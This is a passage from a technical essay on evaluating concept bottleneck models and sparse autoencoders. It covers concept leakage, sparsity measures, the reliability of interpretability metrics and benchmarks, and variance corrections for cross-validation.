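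But a fixed NEC favours some designs over others. Yan and colleagues use a short list of concepts with a dense head, so every class uses every concept. At an NEC of 5, their method has only five concepts for all 200 species, and Srivastava and colleagues measured its accuracy at 3.63%. Yan and colleagues had reported 60.27% with 32 concepts and a different CLIP network.

De Santis and colleagues raise a related objection. In a task with three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, and in a yes-or-no task with one output it allows five. A class whose members look very different may need more, even if each photograph needs only a few. They therefore count concepts per prediction. The contribution of a concept to a class is

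u = |concept score × weight|

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is then

NCC = (1/NC) Σ min{n : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎ ≥ τ(u₁ + … + uₖ)}

The sum runs over all N photographs and C classes. The number of concepts is k, and u₍₁₎ is the largest contribution, u₍₂₎ the next largest. For each photograph and class, the formula finds the fewest concepts needed to make up a share τ of the total contribution. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

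The following invented example has five concepts for the class "gull". Each score is standardised, so zero means an average photograph.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull-like shape | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Forked tail | −1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Hooked bill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Solid wing pattern | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| White upperparts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

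The contributions add up to 5.0, and 95% of that is 4.75. Three concepts give only 4.6 and four give 4.9, so the count for this photograph is 4. A second photograph might have a stronger shape score, with contributions of 4.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. Two concepts then reach 4.8, so its count is 2. The average over both photographs is 3, whereas NEC counts five concepts for this class because all five weights are nonzero.

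When τ is 1, every nonzero contribution counts and NCC equals NEC. When τ is 0.95, up to 5% of the total contribution may be spread over any number of other concepts. At an NCC of 5, 271 of the 278 concepts in De Santis and colleagues' CUB model have a nonzero weight somewhere. NCC therefore limits leakage slightly less strictly than NEC, and the model's accuracy is correspondingly higher, at 73.70% with an NCC of 5 compared with 72.54% with an NEC of 5.

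### Comparing with an untrained layer

Comparing models at equal sparsity doesn't show how much of their accuracy comes from the concepts' meaning, so researchers also need a control with meaningless concepts. Srivastava and colleagues used an untrained concept layer at an NEC of 5 as this control. The table compares it with VLG-CBM and with LF-CBM, an earlier model that also takes its concepts from a language model.

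| Backbone and dataset | Untrained layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

With the ResNet-18 backbone, the untrained layer beats LF-CBM by 15 points on CUB, although it uses only five meaningless concepts per species. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to separate the bird species, so even random mixtures of its activations contain a lot of information about the answer. An accuracy of 70% on CUB would be barely better than this control, though it would look impressive without the comparison.

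### A concept bottleneck built from a sparse autoencoder

De Santis and colleagues wanted a CBM whose concepts come from the black box, on the theory that these would be more useful for the task than concepts a language model suggests. Their model, M-CBM, is built in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the black box's activations, then remove latents that are rarely or never active and have little effect on the black box's predictions.
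2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten photographs that activate a latent strongly and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference. Merge names with nearly the same meaning.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 photographs.
4. Train a new concept layer on those answers, using the frozen backbone's activations.
5. Train a sparse linear head to predict the label from the concept scores.

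The SAE selects the concepts and the photographs to annotate, but it isn't part of the finished model. Annotating costs about $0.14 per concept, or roughly $370 for ImageNet.

The M-CBM pipeline produced 278 concepts for CUB; 73 for ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses; and 2,648 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. M-CBM's accuracy on each dataset is an average over three seeds.

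| Dataset | Black box | M-CBM, NCC of 5 | Gap in points | Best other CBM, NCC of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 73.70% | 2.97 | 69.12% |
| ISIC2018 | 79.37% | 72.75% | 6.62 | 64.55% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 3.97 | 62.20% |

M-CBM beats the other CBMs on all three datasets but never matches the black box. The gap is largest for skin lesions, where M-CBM makes about a third more mistakes than the black box, or roughly 100 more on the 1,500 test images. Averaging over six NCC levels from 5 to 30 reduces the gaps to 2.49, 3.86 and 2.51 points.

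M-CBM's parameter counts correspond to a linear concept layer followed by a linear head, and a ResNet also ends in a linear layer. Both models are therefore linear classifiers on the same activations, so the gap must come from the concept annotations, the sparse head or the training, rather than from a nonlinear decision boundary. Fitting an equally sparse head directly to the activations would help separate these causes.

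On ImageNet, M-CBM has 2,648 concepts, more than the 2,048 activations, so the number of concepts doesn't prevent leakage. A dense head could match the black box even if the concepts meant nothing, and only the sparsity of the head prevents this.

### Birds and pizza

De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage on CUB by replacing every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and annotating the photographs again. They began with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to look for each concept. To save computing time, VLG-CBM first assigns each concept to certain species and searches for it only in photographs of those species. With the random phrases, the model reached black-box accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, or one or two concepts per prediction.

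The annotation procedure explains this result. If the detector can find "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, a model that learns the concept has practically learned the species. De Santis and colleagues so exclude the original VLG-CBM from their main comparison and use a version that looks for every concept in every photograph. With that change, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better at low NCC. The original VLG-CBM's results in the table of untrained layers may therefore also be inflated. The species-level labels that Koh and colleagues used for CUB create a milder form of the problem.

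M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either from an NCC of 10 upwards. Five of the six NCC levels in the averaged results are 10 or more. On CUB, those averages are therefore weak evidence of whether the concepts match their names, and the result at an NCC of 5 is better evidence.

At an NEC of 5, M-CBM reaches 72.54% accuracy on CUB, less than four points above the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues got from an untrained layer on a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 71.23% and 41.49%, a difference of about 30 points. These differences are approximate because the figures come from separate studies with different layer widths, but they suggest that ImageNet is a much better test of whether named concepts help.

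De Santis and colleagues got a consistent result when they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, which produced fewer concepts and whose annotations were harder to learn. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by only 2.3 points on CUB and 5.4 on ISIC2018, but by 15.4 on ImageNet. They suggest that CUB and ISIC2018 may be more prone to leakage because separating their classes takes less information. They also acknowledge that controlling NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since CBMs trained on random words still do far better than chance.

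### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use them instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and test results, where simple models often do as well as complex ones.

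One carefully built CBM lost three to seven points of accuracy on three image datasets when its explanations had to be short. This doesn't refute Rudin, because another interpretable model might do better. Poor annotations may also explain some of the loss. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on CUB 69% of the time when it judged 25 photographs at once, and 74% when it judged them one at a time, which would have cost 25 times as much. The human labels are noisy, so these figures don't measure GPT-4.1's true accuracy.

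M-CBM also falls short of what Rudin asks for. People can read how its concepts lead to an answer, but the step from image to concept is still a black box, as De Santis and colleagues point out. A model that was readable throughout might lose either more accuracy than M-CBM or less.

Closing the accuracy gap wouldn't prove Rudin right either, since VLG-CBM closed it with concepts like "bird pizza". Leakage makes the accuracy lost by relying on named concepts look smaller than it is, while bad annotations and poor training make it look larger. The measured gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that loss.

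## Measuring interpretability alongside accuracy

A CBM that is three points less accurate than a black box may still be worth using if people can trust its concept scores, and without that trust even a CBM that matches the black box may not be. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people can trust the concept scores, so a fair comparison also needs to measure how interpretable each model is. But several popular interpretability metrics are flawed, because they barely change when researchers hold part of a model at random values.

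### Right answers from wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied several kinds of CBM, including ones that use only a few concepts for each image. They found that high accuracy often came at the expense of concept precision:

precision = (active concepts that are really in the image) / (all active concepts)

Suppose a CBM correctly predicts "gull" from five active concepts, but annotators found only two of them in the photograph. The explanation is short, but its precision is 40%. NCC would not reveal this problem because it counts the concepts behind a prediction without checking whether they appear in the photograph.

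Concept accuracy, as usually measured, can also hide the problem, because most concepts are absent from most images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a CUB photograph has, on average, 32 of the 312 attributes. A model that marks every attribute as absent therefore gets an average of 280 right, a concept accuracy of about 90%.

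A model can score 100% on precision by naming one easy concept correctly and missing 20 others. Panousis and Marcos therefore combine precision with task accuracy and sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive, in a score called Clarity. In their human study, Clarity followed people's trust in a model more closely than standard measures did.

The three parts are more useful separately when comparing models. Sparsity also depends on the length of the concept list. Five active concepts give a sparsity of 0.90 on a list of 50 and 0.995 on a list of 1,000, although a person reads five concepts in both cases. Reporting the number of active concepts avoids this dependence.

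### Three measures for all three models

Concept precision can't be measured for a black box, because a black box has no named concepts. But all three models turn a photograph into a list of hidden values, so if the test photographs have concept annotations, researchers can measure three things for each model.

One measure of interpretability is how well the hidden layer as a whole reveals a concept such as white upperparts. For the black box and the SAE, researchers fit a linear classifier that predicts the concept from all the hidden values, then evaluate it on test photographs. For the CBM, they should use only the score assigned to that concept, since the other scores may carry leaked information about it. Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison when they probed their standard network for bird concepts.

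The CBM has an advantage here because it learned from the annotations, so the multitask black box is the fairer comparison. A linear probe for each concept on the original activations is also useful because it shows how much concept information was available. A black box trained only to separate gulls from terns may not retain information about concepts that don't help distinguish the two birds.

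The number of hidden units needed to read the concept also matters. Researchers can measure this by fitting the k-best readout to the concept instead of the label, using one, two and five units. A CBM needs one unit by design. If the black box reaches 90% with all 128 units but only 60% with the best five, it contains the concept in a form that is hard for people to find.

The remaining measure is whether changing a concept changes the right units. If someone edits a photograph to make a white back dark, the unit for white upperparts should become less active and the units for shape should not change. This measure is the strictest of the three, because a unit can predict a concept without responding to it. For example, a unit that responds to sea in the background might predict white upperparts quite well.

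### Editing one attribute at a time

Pairs of real photographs that differ in a single attribute are rare, so Klotz and colleagues made them with an image generator. For birds, they gave the generator a CUB photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They prompted it to change that attribute in the first photograph and keep the bird's pose and background the same. After checking, they kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, covering 43 attributes. When reviewers rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. For COCO photographs of everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues removed one kind of object and kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs.

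To find which latents should respond to each edit, the researchers counted a latent as "on" when its value was above zero and used F1 to score how well it matched the annotations. Because an SAE may split one concept among several latents, they also built small groups of latents. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show a spotted breast, and latent A is on for 25 of those and no others. Its F1 is 2 × 25/(25 + 40) = 0.77. The method sets those 25 photographs aside and looks for the latent that best fits the other 15 spotted-breast photographs. Latent B is on for 12 of them and for 8 photographs without one. The group counts as on when either latent is on, which is correct for 37 of 45 photographs and raises F1 to 74/85 = 0.87. The search stops when F1 no longer rises or the group reaches its maximum size, three in the main tests.

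Joining latents with "or" works when the SAE has split a concept into cases, such as spotted breasts on different kinds of bird. It doesn't work for Klotz and colleagues' example of a striped belly, where one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Both latents must be active, and "or" would also accept a striped wing.

For each edited pair, their TAPAScore measures whether the matched groups switch on and off as they should:

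TAPAScore = (average change in the group for the added attribute) − (average change in the group for the removed attribute)

Each change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. When a solid breast becomes spotted, a perfect SAE switches the "spotted" group on and the "solid" group off, for a score of 2. The COCO edits only remove objects, so their maximum score is 1, and scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The formula ignores all other latents, but the researchers checked those separately and found that latents matched to untouched attributes stayed stable.

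Their most useful result comes from testing the measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero without training, and the F1 match fell clearly. The monosemanticity score, an existing measure of whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another, hardly changed. Another existing measure, of whether the SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

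Klotz and colleagues also trained four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 latents, and they recommend moderate dictionary sizes. With the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, the match to bird attributes improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, three of the four types had a lower TAPAScore at the largest sizes, even though the match kept improving or levelled off. The fourth, a nested design called Matryoshka, did best at 2,048.

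Part of this decline may come from the limit of three latents per group. The TopK SAEs keep 32 latents active on each photograph, so the average latent is on for 32/128 = 25% of photographs in the smallest dictionary and 32/4,096 = 0.8% in the largest. Three average latents from the largest dictionary can cover at most 2.3% of photographs, while the average bird attribute appears in about 10%, so most edits would not switch those latents on or off. The best-matching latents are presumably on more often than average, but repeating the test with larger groups would show how much the limit matters.

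The researchers fitted a linear probe for every attribute to the original activations and put it through the same tests as an upper bound. Such a probe is much like the concept layer of a linear CBM trained sequentially, so comparing it with an SAE is close to comparing a CBM with an SAE directly. All the SAEs had a much lower F1 match than the probes. Adding a black box would only require passing the same photographs through its hidden layer and adjusting the "on" threshold, because a black-box unit may be above zero on most photographs and still vary with the concept.

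Editing an image tests whether a concept changes a network's units. To test whether those units affect what the network does, researchers change them directly, which is called steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored how well a language model could describe each SAE's latents and how well those latents steered the text. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better. When they kept only the latents that steered best, the correlation disappeared. Researchers who want to claim control over a model therefore have to test it directly, rather than infer it from interpretability scores.

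### Scores from partly random autoencoders

A high interpretability score is good evidence only if a meaningless model scores much lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with three baselines, each with one part of the SAE held at or near random values while the rest trains normally:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting directions, and the encoder learns when to use them.
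- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the dictionary are learned.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents of which about 160 were active on each token. They compared the best baseline on each measure with a fully trained SAE. To measure interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the baseline and 90% for the trained SAE. Probing accuracy from the single best latent was 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for the trained SAE. The third measure was how well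 the model could be edited, for example to place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

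The table is less damaging to SAEs than the headline figures. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and choosing the best baseline for each measure favours the baselines. Across two language models and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The result also depends on which part of the SAE is random. Probing uses only the latent values, which the encoder computes, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn the part that probing measures. The trained SAE scores 0.221 above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Freezing the decoder keeps 87% of that gain, while freezing the encoder keeps 62%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed that probing ignores the decoder by shuffling a trained SAE's dictionary vectors among its latents. Probing accuracy with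 five latents barely changed (0.857 against 0.858), while the editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

The near-tie in editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors start out random but can still learn. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to another direction it has learned. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With fully frozen dictionary vectors, it was about 0.55.

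Still, the frozen encoder's probing accuracy of 0.638 shows that random latents can carry considerable information about a concept. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE. If a paper reports 0.72 without a baseline, readers may assume that the whole gain over 0.50 comes from learned features.

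Reconstruction quality can't replace these measures. In a simulation with 3,200 known features, each SAE had exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. One type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version of the simulation, where some features were much rarer than others, it recovered only 43%.

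### How much the scores vary by themselves

Even a valid measure is of little use if its random variation exceeds the differences between models. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. He scored the same SAE five times, changing only the test's random seed, so all the variation came from the scoring.

These runs give a threshold for comparing two SAEs that researchers have each scored once. If one score has variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The true σ is unknown, so Chanin uses s, the standard deviation of his five runs. Because five runs estimate it only roughly, he replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

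minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this only 5% of the time.

| Measure | Average score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
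| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The 113 datasets come from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and using so many probably explains much of the low noise. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, which is below the threshold for probing on five datasets, so one score for each could not have separated them. A near-tie on a noisy measure is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

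Averaging several scores per SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin gives about 1.6s for three scores and 1.0s for five, but these figures seem to leave out the factor of √2. His formula gives 2.776 × √(2/3) × s = 2.27s for three scores and 2.306 × √(2/5) × s = 1.46s for five.

The last two measures in the table test what happens when researchers switch latents off. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to recognise a profession from biographies in which, say, all the doctors are men. The score shows how much of the resulting bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender. In targeted probe perturbation, researchers switch off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and check whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

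Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation at 28 points during training. When he switched off 50 or more latents, both scores fell for all four SAEs as training went on, which would imply that less training makes a better SAE. The decline could have an innocent explanation. Training may concentrate a concept in a few latents, so that switching off hundreds mostly damages other concepts. But spurious correlation removal also fell for two of the four SAEs at the standard setting of 10 latents. In simulated data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on that measure than 11 of 35 trained ones. At the same setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the features. Chanin advises against using either measure.

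Probing did better in the simulation, where its scores had correlations of up to 0.87 with true quality. It was less able to distinguish strong SAEs from one another, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features when the probe could use 16 latents.

Choosing between similar SAEs is harder still. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. A breakdown of the variance showed a clear difference between the variants on only seven measures, and four of those measure the reconstruction or the share of latents in use rather than interpretability. On nine measures, a different variant won with each seed, so the winner of a one-seed comparison would have depended on the seed. This is weaker evidence, because if winners were random, three seeds would give three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 0.375, or on about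 13 of the 34 measures.

### The bias of best-match scores

Many of these measures are based on how well the best-fitting latent matches a concept. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so it tends to score higher even if its latents are meaningless.

Choosing the latent on training data stops chance matches with the test labels from inflating its score, but random latents can still score well. Some of them vary with a concept in both training and new data, and a larger dictionary contains more of them. Chanin gave random weights to an SAE with 16,384 latents and adjusted it to have the same number of active latents as a trained one. Its five best latents still reached a test accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE.

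Researchers can avoid the bias toward larger dictionaries by giving every SAE the same dictionary size, or measure it by scoring a random dictionary of equal size. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained one. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.40 and a large one 0.45, while untrained versions score 0.15 and 0.25. The large SAE has the higher raw score, but after subtraction the small one scores 0.25 and the large one 0.20.

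The same correction matters when comparing the three kinds of model. For gulls and terns, a search for the best unit has 300 candidates in the SAE and 128 in the black box, while the CBM's unit is fixed in advance. Each model therefore needs an untrained copy as a baseline, with the same number of units and, for the SAE, the same number of active latents.

The frustration score of Parisini and colleagues also relies on a best match. For each pair of concepts, it uses the contradicting dictionary vector with the largest product of similarities. A random dictionary would also contain a vector that contradicts the pair to some extent, and the expected size of that contradiction is easy to estimate for the version of the score that uses ordinary angles. The estimate here is not from their paper.

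On the globe, the SAE has 60 dictionary vectors in a 64-dimensional activation space. If these vectors pointed in random directions and the two concept directions were at right angles, each similarity would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 1/8, and the product of two similarities would have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. On average, half the products would have the sign that counts as a contradiction. The largest such product among the 60 vectors would average about three standard deviations, or 0.047.

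This version's reported scores were 0.045 on the globe and 0.049 in the flat world. Both are about what a random dictionary would score, which may be why this version did not separate the two worlds. The match could be a coincidence, since a trained dictionary is not random and the concept directions may not be at right angles. With 300 vectors instead of 60, a random dictionary in the same space would score higher, at about 0.07.

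The main version of the score weights directions by their effect on the black box's prediction, so fewer directions count and large similarities are more likely by chance. If only 25 directions mattered, all equally, a random dictionary of 60 vectors would score roughly 0.12. In the flat world, where there should be no frustration, the score was 0.126. The flat world is therefore a better baseline than zero. The globe scored 0.198, so the evidence for frustration there is the difference of 0.072.

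The bird result is safer from this bias. Parisini and colleagues compared the two-concept and three-concept CBMs using the same 300 dictionary vectors, so dictionary size can't explain the fall in frustration between them. But we can't conclude that frustration is higher for the globe, at 0.198, than for the birds, because the dictionaries and the spaces differ in size. Scoring several hundred random dictionaries for each task would supply the missing baseline and take little compute, since neither the CBM nor the black box would need retraining.

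## Repeating the random split of the data

The choice of photographs for the test set can change a model's accuracy by several points. In the gull and tern task, each of the ten folds has only about 89 test photographs, and the CBM with two concepts was about 64% accurate. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one when only the choice of test photographs varies, is

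√(0.64 × 0.36 / 89) = 0.051

A model with a true accuracy of 64% could therefore easily score 59% or 69% on a single fold. If the test included all 887 photographs, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

The variation between folds was larger than this. Parisini and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54.7% to 73.1% for this CBM. If they calculated it in the usual way from ten folds with a t-distribution, the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 13 points. For the sarcasm task, each fold has 2,800 headlines and the standard error is only 0.8 points, but the interval for the two-concept CBM implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so most of the variation must come from training. Any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their examples, so the random initialisation may matter more than the choice of training examples.

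### Official splits, folds and random splits

Many public datasets come with an official split that everyone is supposed to use. Scores on its test set measure how well models trained on one particular training set do on new examples. The official split is the right choice for comparing a model with published results, and often the only practical one when training takes a lot of compute. But researchers can't tell from a single split how much the result depends on the training set. If they keep choosing models by their scores on the official test set, they also gradually fit their choices to it.

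The average accuracy in k-fold cross-validation estimates how well the training method does with training sets of the size used in each round, rather than how well any one trained model does. K-fold cross-validation suits small datasets because it tests every example once.

With repeated random splits, researchers choose the number of splits and the size of the test set separately. They draw, say, 25% of the examples for testing, train on the rest, and repeat with a new draw. The average score again describes the training method. However, some examples are tested more often than others, and after five 75:25 splits, about 24% have never been tested (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Repeating ten-fold cross-validation with new random folds avoids this because every repeat tests each example once.

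### Correcting for shared examples

Fifty random 75:25 splits of the bird photographs would produce about 11,100 test predictions, but from only 887 photographs. On average, any two test sets share a quarter of their photographs, and any two training sets share three quarters. If the dataset happens to contain many gulls that suit the CBM, every split will favour the CBM. Averaging over more splits can't remove that error, because every split shares it.

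Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how to allow for this. Suppose each of J splits gives a difference in accuracy between two models. Let V be the variance of one such difference and ρ the correlation between the differences from two splits. The average over all the splits has the variance

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The usual formula assumes that ρ is zero and divides the sample variance S² by J. This goes wrong in two ways when ρ is positive. It leaves out the part of the variance that doesn't shrink with J, and S² is itself too small, because it averages V(1 − ρ) rather than V. Putting the two together gives

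variance of the average = S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The data don't reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with an approximation. They assume that a model's error on a test example depends on the example and the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. The correlation then comes only from shared test examples, and equals the share of the dataset used for testing, n_test/(n_train + n_test). At 75:25 this is 0.25. Substituting it gives the corrected variance:

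corrected variance = S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

Suppose a black box beats a CBM by an average of 1.5 points over 50 splits at 75:25, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points across splits. The uncorrected standard error is 2/√50 = 0.28, so t, the difference divided by its standard error, is 1.5/0.28 = 5.3. The corrected standard error is

2 × √(1/50 + 1/3) = 1.19

and t is only 1.3. Researchers usually want a t of about 2 before they call a difference significant, so a seemingly overwhelming result turns out to be weak. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of splits, with the same average and standard deviation.

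| Splits | Uncorrected standard error | Uncorrected t | Corrected standard error | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.46 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 2.9 | 1.26 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 5.3 | 1.19 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 16.8 | 1.16 | 1.3 |

Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any difference significant by running more splits. The correction prevents this by keeping the standard error above 2 × √(1/3) = 1.15 points, however many splits there are.

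Changing the proportions of the split doesn't lower this floor either. If v is the variance of the difference on a single example and n is the size of the whole dataset, the approximation makes V equal to v/n_test. The part of the variance that remains after endless splitting is then

ρV = (n_test/n) × (v/n_test) = v/n

This floor is the variance from testing each example once. A 90:10 split has a smaller correction term than a 75:25 split, but its smaller test sets make the results vary more, and the two effects cancel. Only more data can lower the floor. In this example, t would reach 2 with about 2.5 times as many examples if the average difference stayed the same.

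*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which compares ways of predicting cognition from brain data, reports the same limit in practice. The researchers repeated ten-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave a correction factor of 1/200 + 1/9 = 0.116 and a standard error about 4.8 times the uncorrected one. They point out that the corrected t grows only with more subjects, in proportion to the square root of their number. A single round of ten folds has a factor of 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211, so 20 times as much computing still reduces the standard error by about a quarter, if the standard deviation across folds stays the same.

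### How reliable the correction is

Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction on 20,000 images of letters. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each, compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on every one, and counted how often each test found a difference that wasn't there. This should have happened 10% of the time. It happened far more often with the uncorrected test on repeated splits, whose error rate Nadeau and Bengio call "ridiculously high". The corrected test's error rate was close to 10% or slightly below. The corrected test was also better at finding real differences than Dietterich's preferred test, which uses ten training runs, even when they threw away 40% of the data to make the comparison possible.

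Using more than 15 splits barely improved the corrected test's ability to find real differences, because further splits reduce the variance very little. At a correlation of 0.25, the variance formula gives V for one split, 0.30V for 15 and 0.25V for infinitely many, so 15 splits achieve 93% of the possible reduction. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) develops formal rules for choosing the number of splits, which also take the size of the training set into account.

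The correction is still an approximation. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, calls the correction factor "heuristic". If training adds noise to every split, for example through random initialisation, the true correlation is lower than the formula assumes and the correction is too large. If the shared training examples affect all the trained models in the same way, the correlation may be higher than assumed and the correction too small.

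The correction has a weaker justification for a single round of k-fold cross-validation. The test sets don't overlap, so the original approximation would imply no correlation and no need for a correction. The folds can still be correlated, though, because their training sets overlap heavily. If every pair of folds has the same correlation, the corrected formula is exactly right when that correlation is 1/k, or 0.1 for ten folds. It overstates the variance if the correlation is lower and understates it if the correlation is higher. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) studies a different kind of test with the same structure. In one limiting case, the correction is too large with three or more folds, while the uncorrected formula always understates the variance if the correlation is positive. According to the paper, neither formula helps if the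 average isn't normally distributed, because the usual thresholds for t no longer apply. Researchers should therefore plot the individual fold results, since an average over eight runs that trained well and two that failed means something different from an average over ten similar runs.

For the two-concept bird CBM, the correction would widen the reported interval by a factor of √(0.211/0.1) = 1.45, from 54.7%–73.1% to about 50.5%–77.3%. The wider interval is probably too cautious, because much of the variation seems to come from individual training runs. The true uncertainty is likely between the two.

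Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method of estimating this variance is right on average for every distribution of data. If all folds have the same variance V and the same correlation ρ, the spread between them gives only V(1 − ρ), which is not enough to recover both V and ρ. For example, if the shared examples raise all ten results by three points, the spread does not change. In an earlier version of the paper, Bengio and Grandvalet warn that simple estimates may grossly understate the variance, and their experiments confirm it.

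The theorem doesn't rule out methods that work well for particular kinds of data or that divide the data differently. Nadeau and Bengio's alternative, the "conservative Z", cuts the dataset into two halves and runs the comparison on each. The two results share no examples, so their squared difference gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for datasets of half the size. That variance should usually be larger than for the full dataset, which makes the test cautious. The researcher repeats this with five to ten different ways of halving the data, so the method takes much more computing than the simple correction. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) proposes another estimate, with a test whose error rate approaches the intended level as the dataset grows.

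Linear probes may need particular care. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) thank Frank Harrell for alerting them that cross-validation's confidence intervals contain the true error less often than they should in high-dimensional logistic regression, where the number of inputs is large compared with the number of examples. A linear probe for gulls and terns fits that description, with 512 inputs and about 798 training photographs.

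### Drawing fresh data instead

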